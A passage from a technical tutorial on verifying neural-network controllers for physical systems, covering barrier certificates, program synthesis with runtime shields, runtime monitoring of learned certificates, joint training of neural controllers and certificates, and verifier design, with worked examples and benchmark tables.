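where T is the time between updates and η is an upper bound on the second derivative of B over that time. If αT is at most 1, B stays at most zero until the next update. They updated the input every 0.05 seconds, and the filter's median computing time was below 0.01 seconds.

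In simulation, every run stayed safe and the quadratic program always had a solution, but the size and shape of the certified region strongly affected performance. With the certificate based on exact sines and cosines, the vehicle reached its goal in all 500 runs, passing within about a millimetre of the obstacle in the median run. With the approximate version, it reached its goal in 92 runs and typically stayed 31 centimetres from the obstacle.

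Chaubey and colleagues do not prove that the quadratic program always has a solution, and for the cart it sometimes has none. At p = 0.5 and v = 0, B = p² + v² − 0.25 is zero, and its rate of change is zero whatever the motor does. For T = 0.05, the tightened condition requires a rate of at most about −0.03, so no input satisfies it. To avoid this, the designer needs a certificate for which some input can push the state strictly inwards at every point on the boundary, which usually means certifying a smaller region.

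## Certifying a simple program drawn from a trained network

Searching for a controller and a certificate together works when the controller is a short formula, such as the cart's controller with its two gains. A trained neural network is usually too large for this, since sum-of-squares (SOS) methods need an extra variable for every unit. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) leave the network unchanged and fit a short program that imitates it. They prove the program safe with a polynomial barrier certificate. The program then takes over whenever the network is about to take the system outside the region that the proof covers.

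### Fitting the program

The running example is an inverted pendulum, which a motor has to keep upright. Its state consists of the angle η and the angular velocity ω. The network that controls the pendulum has two hidden layers of 240 and 200 units, while the program, u = θ₁η + θ₂ω, has only two unknown numbers, θ₁ and θ₂.

To find them, Zhu and colleagues run the program in simulation and score every state s it visits:

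- −(program's action − network's action)² if s is safe,
- −MAX, a large fixed penalty, if s is unsafe.

The synthesis procedure maximises the expected total score. The states come from the program's own runs because small imitation errors can lead the program to states that the network never visits, and it needs sensible actions there too.

The search starts at θ = 0. It draws a random direction δ, runs the programs with parameters θ + νδ and θ − νδ for a small number ν, and moves θ towards the parameters with the higher score, in proportion to the difference in scores. The search uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size and structure don't matter. For the pendulum, the result was u = −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes against the lean.

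Zhu and colleagues also tried training the linear program directly, without a network, on a pendulum whose motor was limited to actions between −1 and 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a safe program, despite much tuning, but imitating a network quickly produced one.

The penalty makes a safe program more likely but proves nothing, for the same reason as the reward penalties in the previous section.

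### Proving safety one region at a time

With θ fixed, only the certificate E is unknown. Zhu and colleagues use an SOS solver to search for a polynomial E, usually of degree 4, that is positive on the unsafe set, is at most zero on the initial set, and never increases when the program takes a step. The region E ≤ 0 is then an invariant of the system under the program.

If the solver finds no certificate, the program may still be safe, and the failure doesn't point to any particular state as the culprit. This is awkward for *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, the general scheme that Zhu and colleagues build on. In that scheme, one procedure proposes a candidate and another checks it. If the check fails, it returns a counterexample, which the next candidate has to handle. Zhu and colleagues get around the problem by treating any initial state without a proof as a counterexample:

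1. Pick an initial state s₀ that lies in none of the invariants found so far.
2. Fit a program and search for an invariant, considering only initial states within a distance r of s₀. At first, r is as large as the whole initial set.
3. If the search fails, halve r and repeat step 2.
4. If it succeeds, store the program with its invariant and return to step 1.
5. Stop when the invariants together contain every initial state.

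Halving r relaxes the condition on the initial set and leaves the other two unchanged. It also lets the program specialise in a smaller region. The invariant can extend well beyond the small set it was built for, so a few programs may be enough, and none of the test systems needed more than four.

The Duffing oscillator, a textbook nonlinear system, needed two programs. It obeys x′ = y and y′ = −0.6y − x − x³ + u. Runs start with |x| ≤ 2.5 and |y| ≤ 2, and both variables must stay within ±5. Starting from a sampled state near the centre, the loop found the program u = 0.39x − 1.41y and an invariant E₁ ≤ 0. This invariant does not contain the initial state (2.249, 2), so the loop fitted a second program, u = 0.88x − 2.34y, with an invariant E₂ ≤ 0.

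Neither invariant alone covers the whole initial set, but together they do. At the corner (−2.5, 2), E₁ is about −62 and E₂ is about 105. At (2.5, 2), E₁ is about 1,678 and E₂ is about −7.

The combined controller uses the first program wherever E₁ ≤ 0, and the second wherever E₁ > 0 and E₂ ≤ 0. The union of the two invariants is itself an invariant of this controller. If E₁ ≤ 0 now, the first program acts and E₁ ≤ 0 still holds at the next step. Otherwise the second program acts and E₂ ≤ 0 still holds. Either way, the next state is in the union, which contains no unsafe state because neither invariant does. A run may switch from the second program to the first, but it cannot switch back.

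The earlier cart with two modes ran off the track because it switched to the weak mode when its state was outside that mode's invariant. Here, a program takes over only when the state is inside that program's invariant.

### The shield

The proof covers the program, but the network may choose a different action at any state. Zhu and colleagues therefore run the network behind a *shield*, which does the following at every step:

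1. Use the model to predict the next state under the network's action.
2. If that state is in the invariant, let the network act.
3. Otherwise, apply the program's action.

The check guarantees that the next state is in the invariant in one case, and the certificate guarantees it in the other. By induction, the shielded system is safe whatever the network outputs, though this does not show that the network is safe on its own.

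This shield checks only one step ahead but still acts in time, because the program can keep the system safe forever from every state the shield accepts.

Suppose the cart moves in time steps of 0.1 under the program u = −p − v. The function B = 3p² + 2pv + 2v² − 2, which earlier proved the cart safe in wind, also works here because each step changes it by −0.18p² + 0.02pv − 0.17v², which is never positive. At p = 0.6 and v = 0.4, B is −0.12. If the network outputs u = −0.3, B will still be negative after the next step, at about −0.02, so the network's action is used. If it outputs u = 0, B would rise to 0.06, so the program's braking action, u = −1, replaces it and B falls to −0.21.

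The rejected action was not dangerous. It would have taken the cart to p = 0.64 with a speed of 0.4, which leaves plenty of room to stop. The shield intervenes when an action would take the cart outside the region covered by the proof, and the boundary of that region may be far from any real danger.

### How often the shield intervened

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables, each in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. In seven of them the network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight the network failed in some runs, and the shield prevented every failure:

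| System | Variables | Failures without shield | Programs | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 2 | 185 | 6.41% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 3 | 65 | 9.65% |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 47 | 4 | 1,799 | 5.62% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 1 | 236 | 4.66% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 1 | 64 | 8.65% |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3.17% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
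| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 1 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

The pendulum, which had to stay within 23° of upright, needed only 65 interventions in five million steps. The 18-variable oscillator, a different system from the Duffing example, needed far more because its network often kept it near the safety limit. Only 74% of those interventions blocked an action that was actually unsafe. Zhu and colleagues attribute the rest to the penalty for unsafe states, which dominated the fitting and made the program resemble the network less. In the 8-car platoon, the network often output another unsafe action right after a correction, so one dangerous episode could take several interventions.

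The programs were safe without the network but slower on all 15 systems, which is the reason for keeping the network. The cart with a pole took an average of 1,913 steps to settle under the program alone and 681 under the shielded network. For the self-driving car, the averages were 514 and 146.

A shield can also make an old network usable in new conditions. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network trained on the lighter one failed in 77 runs. Building a new shield took 581 seconds and prevented all these failures, whereas training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. But the network doesn't learn from the shield's corrections, and after the researchers added an obstacle to the car's route, the shield had to intervene 108,320 times.

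### Choosing the degree of the certificate

A separate experiment varied the degree of E, with a limit of two hours:

| System | Degree | Time to verify | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | None found | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 2 | None found | – | – |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 24.0 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
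| Self-driving car | 8 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| 8-car platoon | 2 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| 8-car platoon | 4 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| 8-car platoon | 8 | None found | – | – |

The intervention counts are much higher than in the main experiment, so the set-ups evidently differed and only the comparison between degrees is informative.

A quadratic was too simple for the pendulum and the car. Each quadratic search in so few variables is quick, so the loop presumably spent its two hours halving r and trying again. Degree 8 took too much computation for the platoon's 16 variables, as the earlier table of computing requirements suggests.

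When polynomials of several degrees worked, the higher degrees gave less restrictive shields because the invariant could take a more complicated shape. But the shield evaluates the polynomial at every step, which takes longer at higher degrees. For the car, going from degree 4 to degree 8 removed only 4% of the interventions and almost quadrupled the extra running time.

### What the proof depends on

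The certificate and the shield rely on the same model, so an error in the model can undermine both. Zhu and colleagues obtain the model with Euler's method, which assumes the state moves in a straight line during each 0.01-second step. They acknowledge that this can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear systems. For the pendulum, they also replace the non-polynomial terms with Taylor expansions.

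A bounded disturbance in the model can account for such errors if the bounds are right. Zhu and colleagues propose estimating the bounds by fitting a normal distribution to observations. A normal distribution has no largest value, so these bounds hold only with some probability. The invariants come from a numerical solver, so a strict proof also needs one of the repairs described in the section on sums of squares.

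The loop may never finish. If no program in the template can be proved safe from some initial state, r keeps halving. Even if every search succeeds, nothing limits how many programs the loop needs. It finished on all 15 test systems. A user who stops it early doesn't know whether the network, the program template or the degree of E is keeping it from finishing.

### Shields for uncertain or changing systems

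Later work on shields aims to reduce the need for an exact model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts from a model with unknown quantities, such as a friction coefficient, and proves the shield safe for any valid bounds on them. As observations tighten the bounds during operation, the shield becomes less restrictive without a new proof. An expert must still specify the form of the model.

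Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, learn the dynamics from data, using a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. Their backup is a linear controller with a known invariant. The network may take the system outside this invariant as long as the backup can, with high probability, bring it back within a fixed number of steps without passing through an unsafe state. This is more permissive than Zhu and colleagues' rule, which never lets the system leave. The proof still depends on the backup, not the network, but the guarantee is now a bound on the probability of failure. The method also assumes that a backup controller and an invariant are already available for a system whose dynamics are otherwise unknown, and finding them may be the hardest part.

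*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also learns the invariant from data. It enlarges the set using one batch of samples, tests the enlarged set on another, and adopts it as the new shield only if it passes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) avoids certificates because a valid one is "often difficult to find". Its shield uses statistical bounds on prediction errors and a limit on how quickly the safety cost can change between nearby states.

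Shields can also protect a network while it is learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the risk of every action in every state of a model and hides the risky actions from the learner. In one test, an agent has to cross slippery ground next to lava. Listing every state works for a grid world but not for a pendulum. A polynomial inequality can cover all of the pendulum's states at once.

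If a new obstacle stays in place, the shield has to correct the network every time the system passes it. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs the certificate once, inside a box around the obstacle, and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere else. The method first recomputes only the last layer of the neural certificate by solving a linear program, and changes the controller inside the box only if that fails.

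Lv and colleagues also verify that the new certificate is at most zero wherever a run can enter the box, and that the old one is at most zero wherever a run can leave it. They need this check because a run that passes the obstacle enters the box and leaves it again. Zhu and colleagues' union does not need it, because each program keeps the system inside that program's invariant.

They compared their method with a shield on two systems, over 200 runs each. The shield intervened between 241 and 1,354 times, depending on the system and the number of obstacles. In the most demanding case, it used 573 seconds of computing time in total, compared with 96 seconds for the repairs. Their shield computes recovery plans during the run, which takes more computation than evaluating a polynomial, so the gap might be smaller for a shield like Zhu and colleagues'.

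### Checking a certificate while the system runs

All these shields need a trusted backup or a reliable way to predict danger. Other methods start with a learned certificate that nobody has fully verified and check it during operation, only at the states the system visits.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, monitor the network and its certificate together. Their monitor warns when the system becomes unsafe or when the certificate violates one of its conditions. The second warning can come before the system becomes unsafe. The monitor needs no model of the system, because it estimates the Lie derivative from the change in the certificate's value between two observations. The method has no backup controller and uses the warnings to retrain the network and the certificate. States that no run has visited remain unchecked.

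*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that, at each step, computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a fixed time and verifies the certificate there. This region is usually a tiny part of the whole domain, so verifying it takes much less computation than verifying the whole domain. Each check must finish before the next observation for the warning to come in time.

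The test case for the monitor was a model of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new control action every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier ran for more than two hours on a certificate with eight layers of 16 units without producing a result. The monitor found violations in that certificate, averaging less than 16 milliseconds per step while looking up to 20 seconds ahead. It flagged 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and 164 with a 20-second lookahead. A false certificate may therefore still hold at all the states that matter for a particular run. However, the checks become slower near the boundary of the certified region, and a warning there may leave too little time to react.

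For systems with random disturbances, a certificate limits only the average change of B, so a single rise proves nothing. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, accumulate evidence in a way that resembles betting. A score starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

1 + λ·(change in B),

where the monitor chooses the stake λ ≥ 0 before it observes the change and keeps it small enough that the score can't become negative. If B does not rise on average, the expected score never grows, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm at a score of 20 is therefore false in at most 5% of runs with a valid certificate, however long they last.

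Cao and colleagues tried the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained network, after introducing faults such as rotated motion commands. The arm left its permitted workspace in 46.11% of 180 runs. Stopping it at the first alarm reduced this to 10.56%. They used a lower threshold early in each run to get faster alarms, which raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. No false alarms occurred in the runs without faults. In some of the remaining failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

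An alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not necessarily mean that the system is in danger. In another of their tests, added noise made a valid certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47.27% of the runs, but the system never left its safe set.

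## Training a neural controller with a neural certificate

A shield leaves the neural controller itself unverified. The alternative is to represent the barrier certificate as a second neural network and train both networks together until the verification conditions hold.

A *neuron* computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies a fixed function, its *activation*. A certificate with one *hidden layer* of neurons between the state and the output has the form

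B(x) = w₁·a(v₁·x + b₁) + … + wₘ·a(vₘ·x + bₘ) + c,

where a is the activation and the other letters except x are parameters. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, pose the same joint search for a controller and a certificate as before, with networks as the templates.

Training replaces the convex solver with *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers an error measure, the *loss*. Alternation got stuck on the cart because it could not change the gain and the certificate at the same time. Gradient descent changes both at once and may pass through invalid pairs on the way to a valid one. It can still get stuck elsewhere, in which case programs usually restart it from new random parameters.

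### From conditions to penalties

Zhao and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty on sampled states:

- Initial set: max(0, B(x) + ε₁)
- Unsafe set: max(0, −B(x) + ε₂)
- Decrease: max(0, LB(x) + ε₃), for samples in the domain with |B(x)| ≤ ε₄

LB is the Lie derivative under the current controller. Each penalty is zero where its condition holds with a margin of at least ε₁, ε₂ or ε₃, and elsewhere grows in proportion to the shortfall. The loss is a weighted sum of the penalties over all samples.

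The strict version of the third condition applies only to states where B = 0, and a finite sample will almost never contain one, so training uses the band |B| ≤ ε₄ around that surface instead. Only the third penalty depends on the controller, so only this penalty trains the controller to be safe. The samples are single states, so training does not require simulating trajectories.

Zero loss does not prove that the conditions hold between the samples. For the cart with u = −0.9p − v, the candidate B = p² + v² − 0.5 incurs no penalty at any sample on a grid with a spacing of 0.1, given ε₄ = 0.01 and no margins. But the Lie derivative is 0.2pv − 2v², which is positive for v between 0 and 0.1p. At v = 0.05 and p ≈ 0.705, B is zero and rising at a rate of 0.002. This violation lies between the grid samples at v = 0 and v = 0.1.

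With a margin of ε₃ = 0.01, the problem becomes visible: the samples at p = 0.7 with v = 0 and v = 0.1 now have penalties of 0.01 and 0.004. The candidate B = p² + pv + v² − 0.5 removes these penalties. Its Lie derivative is below −0.4 throughout the band, and B itself is at most −0.125 on the initial disc and at least 0.25 on the unsafe set.

The size of a margin means little by itself, as with ε in the sum-of-squares constraints, because training can meet a larger margin just by scaling up the certificate. Multiplying B by 10 also makes the band ten times thinner, so fewer samples fall inside it.

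### A car that follows a line

Zhao and colleagues' main example is the line-following car mentioned earlier, which moves at a constant speed of 1. Its state is its distance d from the line and its heading error θ, with d′ = sin θ and θ′ = −u. It starts with |d| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ π/16, and states with |d| > 5 or |θ| > π/2 are unsafe.

The controller has 5 hidden neurons and the certificate has 10, which makes 62 parameters. The training data include a grid of 256 by 256 states covering the domain. Zhao and colleagues first trained with ε₄ = 0.01 and no margins. The loss reached zero, but the controller and certificate failed the formal check. They then raised the margin on the derivative to 0.01 and continued training, and the new pair passed.

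The first pair may have been valid. The solver approximated the certificate's activation function with straight line segments and allowed for the error, so it could reject a certificate whose derivative was negative but too close to zero. The margin has to cover this error as well as the gaps between samples.

The margin could not have replaced the check. On this grid, a state can be about 0.025 from the nearest sample. A margin of 0.01 covers that gap only if the Lie derivative changes by less than 0.4 per unit of distance, and Zhao and colleagues did not establish such a bound.

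For harder systems they add a fourth penalty, on the same band:

max(0, LB / (‖∇B‖·‖f‖) + ε₅).

The fraction divides the Lie derivative by the lengths of the gradient and the vector field, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the gradient is (−0.01, 1) and the motion is (100, 0). The Lie derivative is −1, which looks safely negative, but an error of 0.02 in the first component of the gradient can change it to +1. The cosine is about −0.01, so the motion is almost parallel to the surface. Scaling B doesn't change the cosine, so training can meet this margin only by changing the direction of the motion or the surface. For a bicycle model, ε₅ was 0.35, which requires the motion to cross the surface at an angle of at least 20 degrees.

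In a simulation from d = −1, the verified car stayed within the safety limit of 5 but far from the line. The loss did not reward following the line. Raising the margin on the unsafe set to 0.8 brought the car closer, but it still settled more than 0.5 away.

Zhao and colleagues then added two penalties to make the target the system's only resting point. One requires the vector field to have a length of at least 0.05 at every sample more than 0.1 from the target, and the other requires it to be almost zero at the target. The car then settled close to the line. Reducing the 0.1 distance made it settle faster but overshoot more. These penalties encourage stability but don't prove it, because the undamped cart, which swings forever, satisfies both.

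They applied the method to five systems on a laptop, with the same network sizes throughout:

| System | Variables | Average training time (seconds) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 219 | 15 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 766 | 1,345 |
| Academic example | 3 | 891 | 6,071 |

The Duffing oscillator has the same initial and unsafe sets as in earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who needed two linear programs and two invariants to cover them. Here one small network and one certificate were enough, and they passed the check without any margins. Training times varied widely with the random start, from 241 to 2,522 seconds for the academic example. The checking times for the three-variable systems are the more serious obstacle to larger problems.

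### Feeding counterexamples back

Zhao and colleagues respond to a failed check by raising the margins. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, instead follow the counterexample-guided scheme described earlier and use the counterexamples as training data. Their systems have no controller left to design, so only the certificate is unknown:

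1. Train the certificate on 500 to 1,000 random samples.
2. Ask a verifier for a state that violates any of the conditions. If there is none, stop.
3. Scatter random points around the counterexample, since nearby states probably violate the condition too.
4. Move these points in the direction that makes the violation worse, using the gradient of B or of its Lie derivative.
5. Add the points to the samples and resume training.

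Steps 3 and 4 matter because a single new point has little influence among hundreds of others, and getting more counterexamples from the verifier takes much longer than generating nearby points.

Peruffo and colleagues found that, with the simple penalties, training stopped as soon as the samples barely satisfied the conditions, and the verifier then easily found a violation nearby. They therefore added a small reward for samples that satisfy a condition by more than the required amount, and capped it so that training would not keep improving one condition while neglecting the others.

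The second fault is that training can remove the derivative penalty by changing B until the band contains no samples, since only samples inside the band can incur it. Peruffo and colleagues saw this happen whatever width they chose. They therefore reward negative derivatives inside the band instead of penalising positive ones, so that an empty band yields no reward. They also widen the band on the unsafe side. In their experiments it contained every sample with B ≥ −0.1.

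The counterexamples greatly reduced the data needed. On a three-variable obstacle-avoidance problem, an earlier method that sampled the whole domain uniformly used about 2.1 million samples and trained for 3,165 seconds. Peruffo and colleagues used 500 samples and trained for 20 seconds. Across eight systems, they needed between one and eight rounds. A linear system with eight variables took 96 seconds of training and 75 seconds of checking.

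They also passed polynomial candidates from SOSTOOLS to a verifier. SOSTOOLS produced candidates for five of the eight systems, but the verifier confirmed only one. It refuted another and timed out on the other three, whose coefficients varied widely in size and had many decimal places.

The conditions published by Peruffo and colleagues are flawed because they only require the Lie derivative to be at most zero where B = 0, which does not imply safety. Their verifier checks this same condition. Some of their networks have cubic activations, so they can represent the misleading certificate x³. Training rewards negative derivatives, which makes such a certificate unlikely, but the verifier would not reject it. Edwards and colleagues use the strict inequality in their 2025 review.

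### Adding the controller with Fossil

FOSSIL automates this loop, and *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) extends it to train a controller together with the certificate. The user supplies the dynamics and the sets, then chooses the layers, the activations, the number of samples and the verifier. The tool returns a fixed control law with a certificate for the closed loop, whereas a control barrier function leaves the input to be chosen later.

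Before each check, the tool rounds the certificate's coefficients, because tiny or very long numbers slow the verifier down. The verifier then checks the rounded function, so rounding cannot invalidate the proof.

The tool also supports tasks such as reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe set. For these tasks, the review reports that the penalty on the Lie derivative is often too weak a guide for the controller. The Lie derivative combines the gradient of the certificate with the motion, and early in training both are poor. Edwards and colleagues therefore add a term that depends on the controller alone, the average over all samples x of

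x·f(x) / (‖x‖·‖f(x)‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the motion and the direction away from the origin, so minimising it turns the motion towards the origin. On six control problems with ten runs each, the term raised the success rate from 80% to 97% and cut the average time from 10.6 to 7.1 seconds. The term encourages motion towards the origin but does not require it, and some systems cannot move that way from every state. For example, when the cart is at rest away from the centre, any nonzero force moves it at right angles to the direction of the centre in state space.

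The review covers 26 benchmarks, each run ten times from different random starts. Most succeeded in at least nine runs, and the worst succeeded in five. A safety problem with three variables and one control input succeeded in nine runs and took 12 seconds on average, including 2.5 seconds of training. An eight-variable system without a control input succeeded in seven runs and took 52 seconds on average.

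The new version was also more reliable than the first. On a two-variable safety problem, using a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, the success rate rose from 50% to 100% and the average time fell from 102 to 14 seconds. Edwards and colleagues attribute such gains to a better loss function, better communication between training and checking, and a cleaner implementation.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) remarks that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works surprisingly well on many kinds of problem. But the evidence for controller design comes from small systems. In the *Fossil 2.0* benchmarks, no system with a control input has more than three variables, and every controller has a single hidden layer of fewer than ten neurons. In the review, almost all the controllers are linear, so they are no more expressive than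 the cart's u = −k₁p − k₂v.

### Training on regions instead of samples

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that training on counterexamples typically needs a carefully designed starting point and may produce networks that are hard to verify even when they are correct. Both problems arise because the loss measures values at points, whereas the verifier needs bounds that hold over whole regions. Several recent methods therefore include those bounds in the loss.

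For example, a single calculation can bound the certificate B = p² + pv + v² − 0.5 at all of the infinitely many states in the box 0.4 ≤ p ≤ 0.5, 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.1. In this box, p² lies between 0.16 and 0.25, pv between 0 and 0.05, and v² between 0 and 0.01, so B lies between −0.34 and −0.19.

Such bounds are always valid but can be loose. Bounding the two terms of x − x separately on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a range from −1 to 1, although the true value is always 0. Smaller regions usually give tighter bounds. Zonotopes, which are shapes described by a centre and a list of directions along which a point may move by limited amounts, also help. They preserve linear relationships, so they give 0 for x − x.

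Kranzlmüller and colleagues train certificates entirely on such bounds. Their loss is the sum of

- max(0, ε − the lower bound of B on the unsafe set),
- max(0, the upper bound of B on the initial set),
- max(0, ε + the upper bound of LB), for every region in a collection that covers the surface B = 0.

If the loss is zero, each of its terms is zero, so B is at least ε on the unsafe set and at most zero on the initial set, and its Lie derivative is at most −ε wherever B = 0. Apart from rounding errors in the bounds, zero loss therefore proves that B is a barrier certificate, and no separate check is needed.

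The third term requires a set of regions that together contain every state where B = 0. To find them, the method repeatedly splits the domain and discards the parts where the bounds on B exclude zero. It does this at every training step because the surface B = 0 moves as the parameters change. Unlike the band of samples, the set of regions can't become empty while the surface exists, so training can't avoid the derivative penalty by making B steeper.

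Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran 13 benchmarks ten times each, and every run succeeded. The table shows average times in seconds for eight of the benchmarks, with FOSSIL's success rate in brackets:

| Benchmark | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 (100%) | 0.8 |
| Peruffo | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 7.7 |
| Peruffo | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 67.8 |
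| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 | 5.7 (90%) | Failed |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 (100%) | 0.3 |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 (100%) | 16.9 |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 (100%) | Not applicable |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 (100%) | Not applicable |

Set-based training was faster than FOSSIL on 9 of the 13 benchmarks, although FOSSIL ran on a more powerful processor. But the networks and training settings were chosen separately for each benchmark, which helps explain the perfect success rate. Every certificate for a system with four or more variables was a single linear layer, and therefore a linear function of the state. The eight-variable certificates of Peruffo and colleagues and of FOSSIL were linear too. These results show that the methods can handle many variables when a flat surface separates the sets, but they provide little evidence about curved certificates in high dimensions.

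Kranzlmüller and colleagues verify given dynamics rather than design a controller, but the idea extends to controllers because the bounds depend smoothly enough on both networks' parameters for gradient descent to improve them. Li and colleagues describe such *certified training* for a controller and a certificate together. They divide the domain into boxes, penalise each box whose bound fails to prove the condition, and split the boxes where training makes no progress. They also keep a penalty on counterexamples, which are easier to find in small boxes. On a quadrotor model moving in a plane, the resulting networks took a fifth as long to verify as networks trained on counterexamples. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also designs controllers this way, for systems with random disturbances.

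### Choosing the settings

Most failures in training have a recognisable symptom:

| Problem | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate network too small | The loss stays well above zero after several restarts | Add neurons or a nonlinear layer |
| Certificate network too large | Success depends heavily on the random start, or the check runs out of time | Remove layers, or try a linear or quadratic certificate |
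| Margins too small | The loss is zero but the check fails | Raise the margins gradually and continue training |
| Margins too large | The loss settles just above zero | Lower the margins |
| Band too thin | The derivative penalty is zero because the band is nearly empty | Widen the band, or reward negative derivatives inside it |
| Band too wide | Penalties remain only at states far from B = 0 | Narrow the band |
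| Loss weights unbalanced | One condition keeps failing while the others hold easily | Raise the weight of the failing condition |
| Too few samples | Each check finds a counterexample in a new place | Add samples, including points around each counterexample |
| No reward for performance | The check passes but the system behaves badly | Add a performance term and check again |

A larger network can represent more certificates, but training it does not always find one more often. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared a linear function with networks of one and two hidden layers. On the four-variable Peruffo benchmark, the linear function always succeeded, while the network with two hidden layers succeeded in 30% to 50% of runs, depending on how finely the method split the domain. On the Exponential benchmark, the linear function never succeeded, while the larger network succeeded in up to 90%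 of runs. They conclude that the required network size depends more on the dynamics than on the number of variables.

Splitting into smaller regions can matter as much as the choice of network. On the three-variable Lyapunov benchmark, the network with one hidden layer never succeeded with the coarsest splitting but always succeeded with two of the finer ones. So if the loss stalls in set-based training, it makes sense to try smaller regions before concluding that the network is too small.

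The certificate's activation function must be differentiable everywhere because the third condition contains the gradient of B. This rules out max(0, x), which has a kink at zero. Zhao and colleagues use max(0, x) in the controller, which only has to be locally Lipschitz, and use the smooth approximation x/2 + √(x²/4 + 0.0001) in the certificate.

Polynomial activations give the verifier an ordinary polynomial to check, but the degree multiplies from layer to layer, so two layers of cubic neurons give degree 9. Peruffo and colleagues kept the degree low by alternating polynomial layers with linear ones. They used tanh, an S-shaped function, for a problem whose initial and unsafe sets were complicated and non-convex.

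The weights depend partly on how the loss combines penalties across samples. If it sums them, a set with ten times as many samples has ten times as much influence. Edwards and colleagues average each penalty over its own samples, which removes this effect for the initial and unsafe sets. Zhao and colleagues instead set the weights by hand. For their three-variable systems, they used weights of 1 for the initial and unsafe sets, 0.1 for the derivative penalties, and 0.01 for the stability penalties.

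A uniform grid is practical only in low dimensions. With 256 points per variable, two variables need 65,536 samples and three need almost 17 million. Random samples supplemented with counterexamples avoid this growth in the training data, though the verifier still has to cover the whole domain.

Limits on the control input are best built into the controller. Zhao and colleagues clip the output of the last layer, so the car's steering input stays between −3 and 3 at every state, whatever the network's parameters. *Fossil 2.0* suggests penalizing large inputs, which makes them less common but doesn't guarantee that the input stays within a limit.

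## Checking a neural certificate on every state

Training tests a certificate only at sampled states, so a separate program, the verifier, has to cover all the others. It does so by searching for a violation. For a given closed loop and candidate B, a violation is any of the following:

- a state in the initial set with B > 0,
- a state in the unsafe set with B ≤ 0,
- a state in the domain with B = 0 and a Lie derivative of at least zero.

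If no such state exists, B meets the strict version of the conditions and is a barrier certificate. The search can prove that there is no violation, find one, or end undecided because time runs out or the calculations are too coarse. Only the proof justifies accepting B. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false certificate, but a sound verifier may leave many true ones undecided.

A control barrier function doesn't specify the input, so a violation is a state where no allowed input keeps B from rising too fast. The verifier usually doesn't have to search over inputs as well as states, because checking the inputs at their limits is enough, as in Dai and Permenter's method. For the cart with |u| ≤ 0.5 and B = p² + v² − 0.5, the lowest possible value of B′ is 2pv − |v|, so the verifier only has to search over p and v.

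A valid barrier function can fail verification when it is checked together with a particular controller. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) trained a barrier function B for an aircraft that must avoid a tree trunk. A conventional solver rejected B because, at one state just inside the certified region, the aircraft's controller made B rise at a rate of 1.30. With no steering, B would have fallen slightly at that state. The barrier function was valid, and the controller only needed a safety filter.

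### Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic

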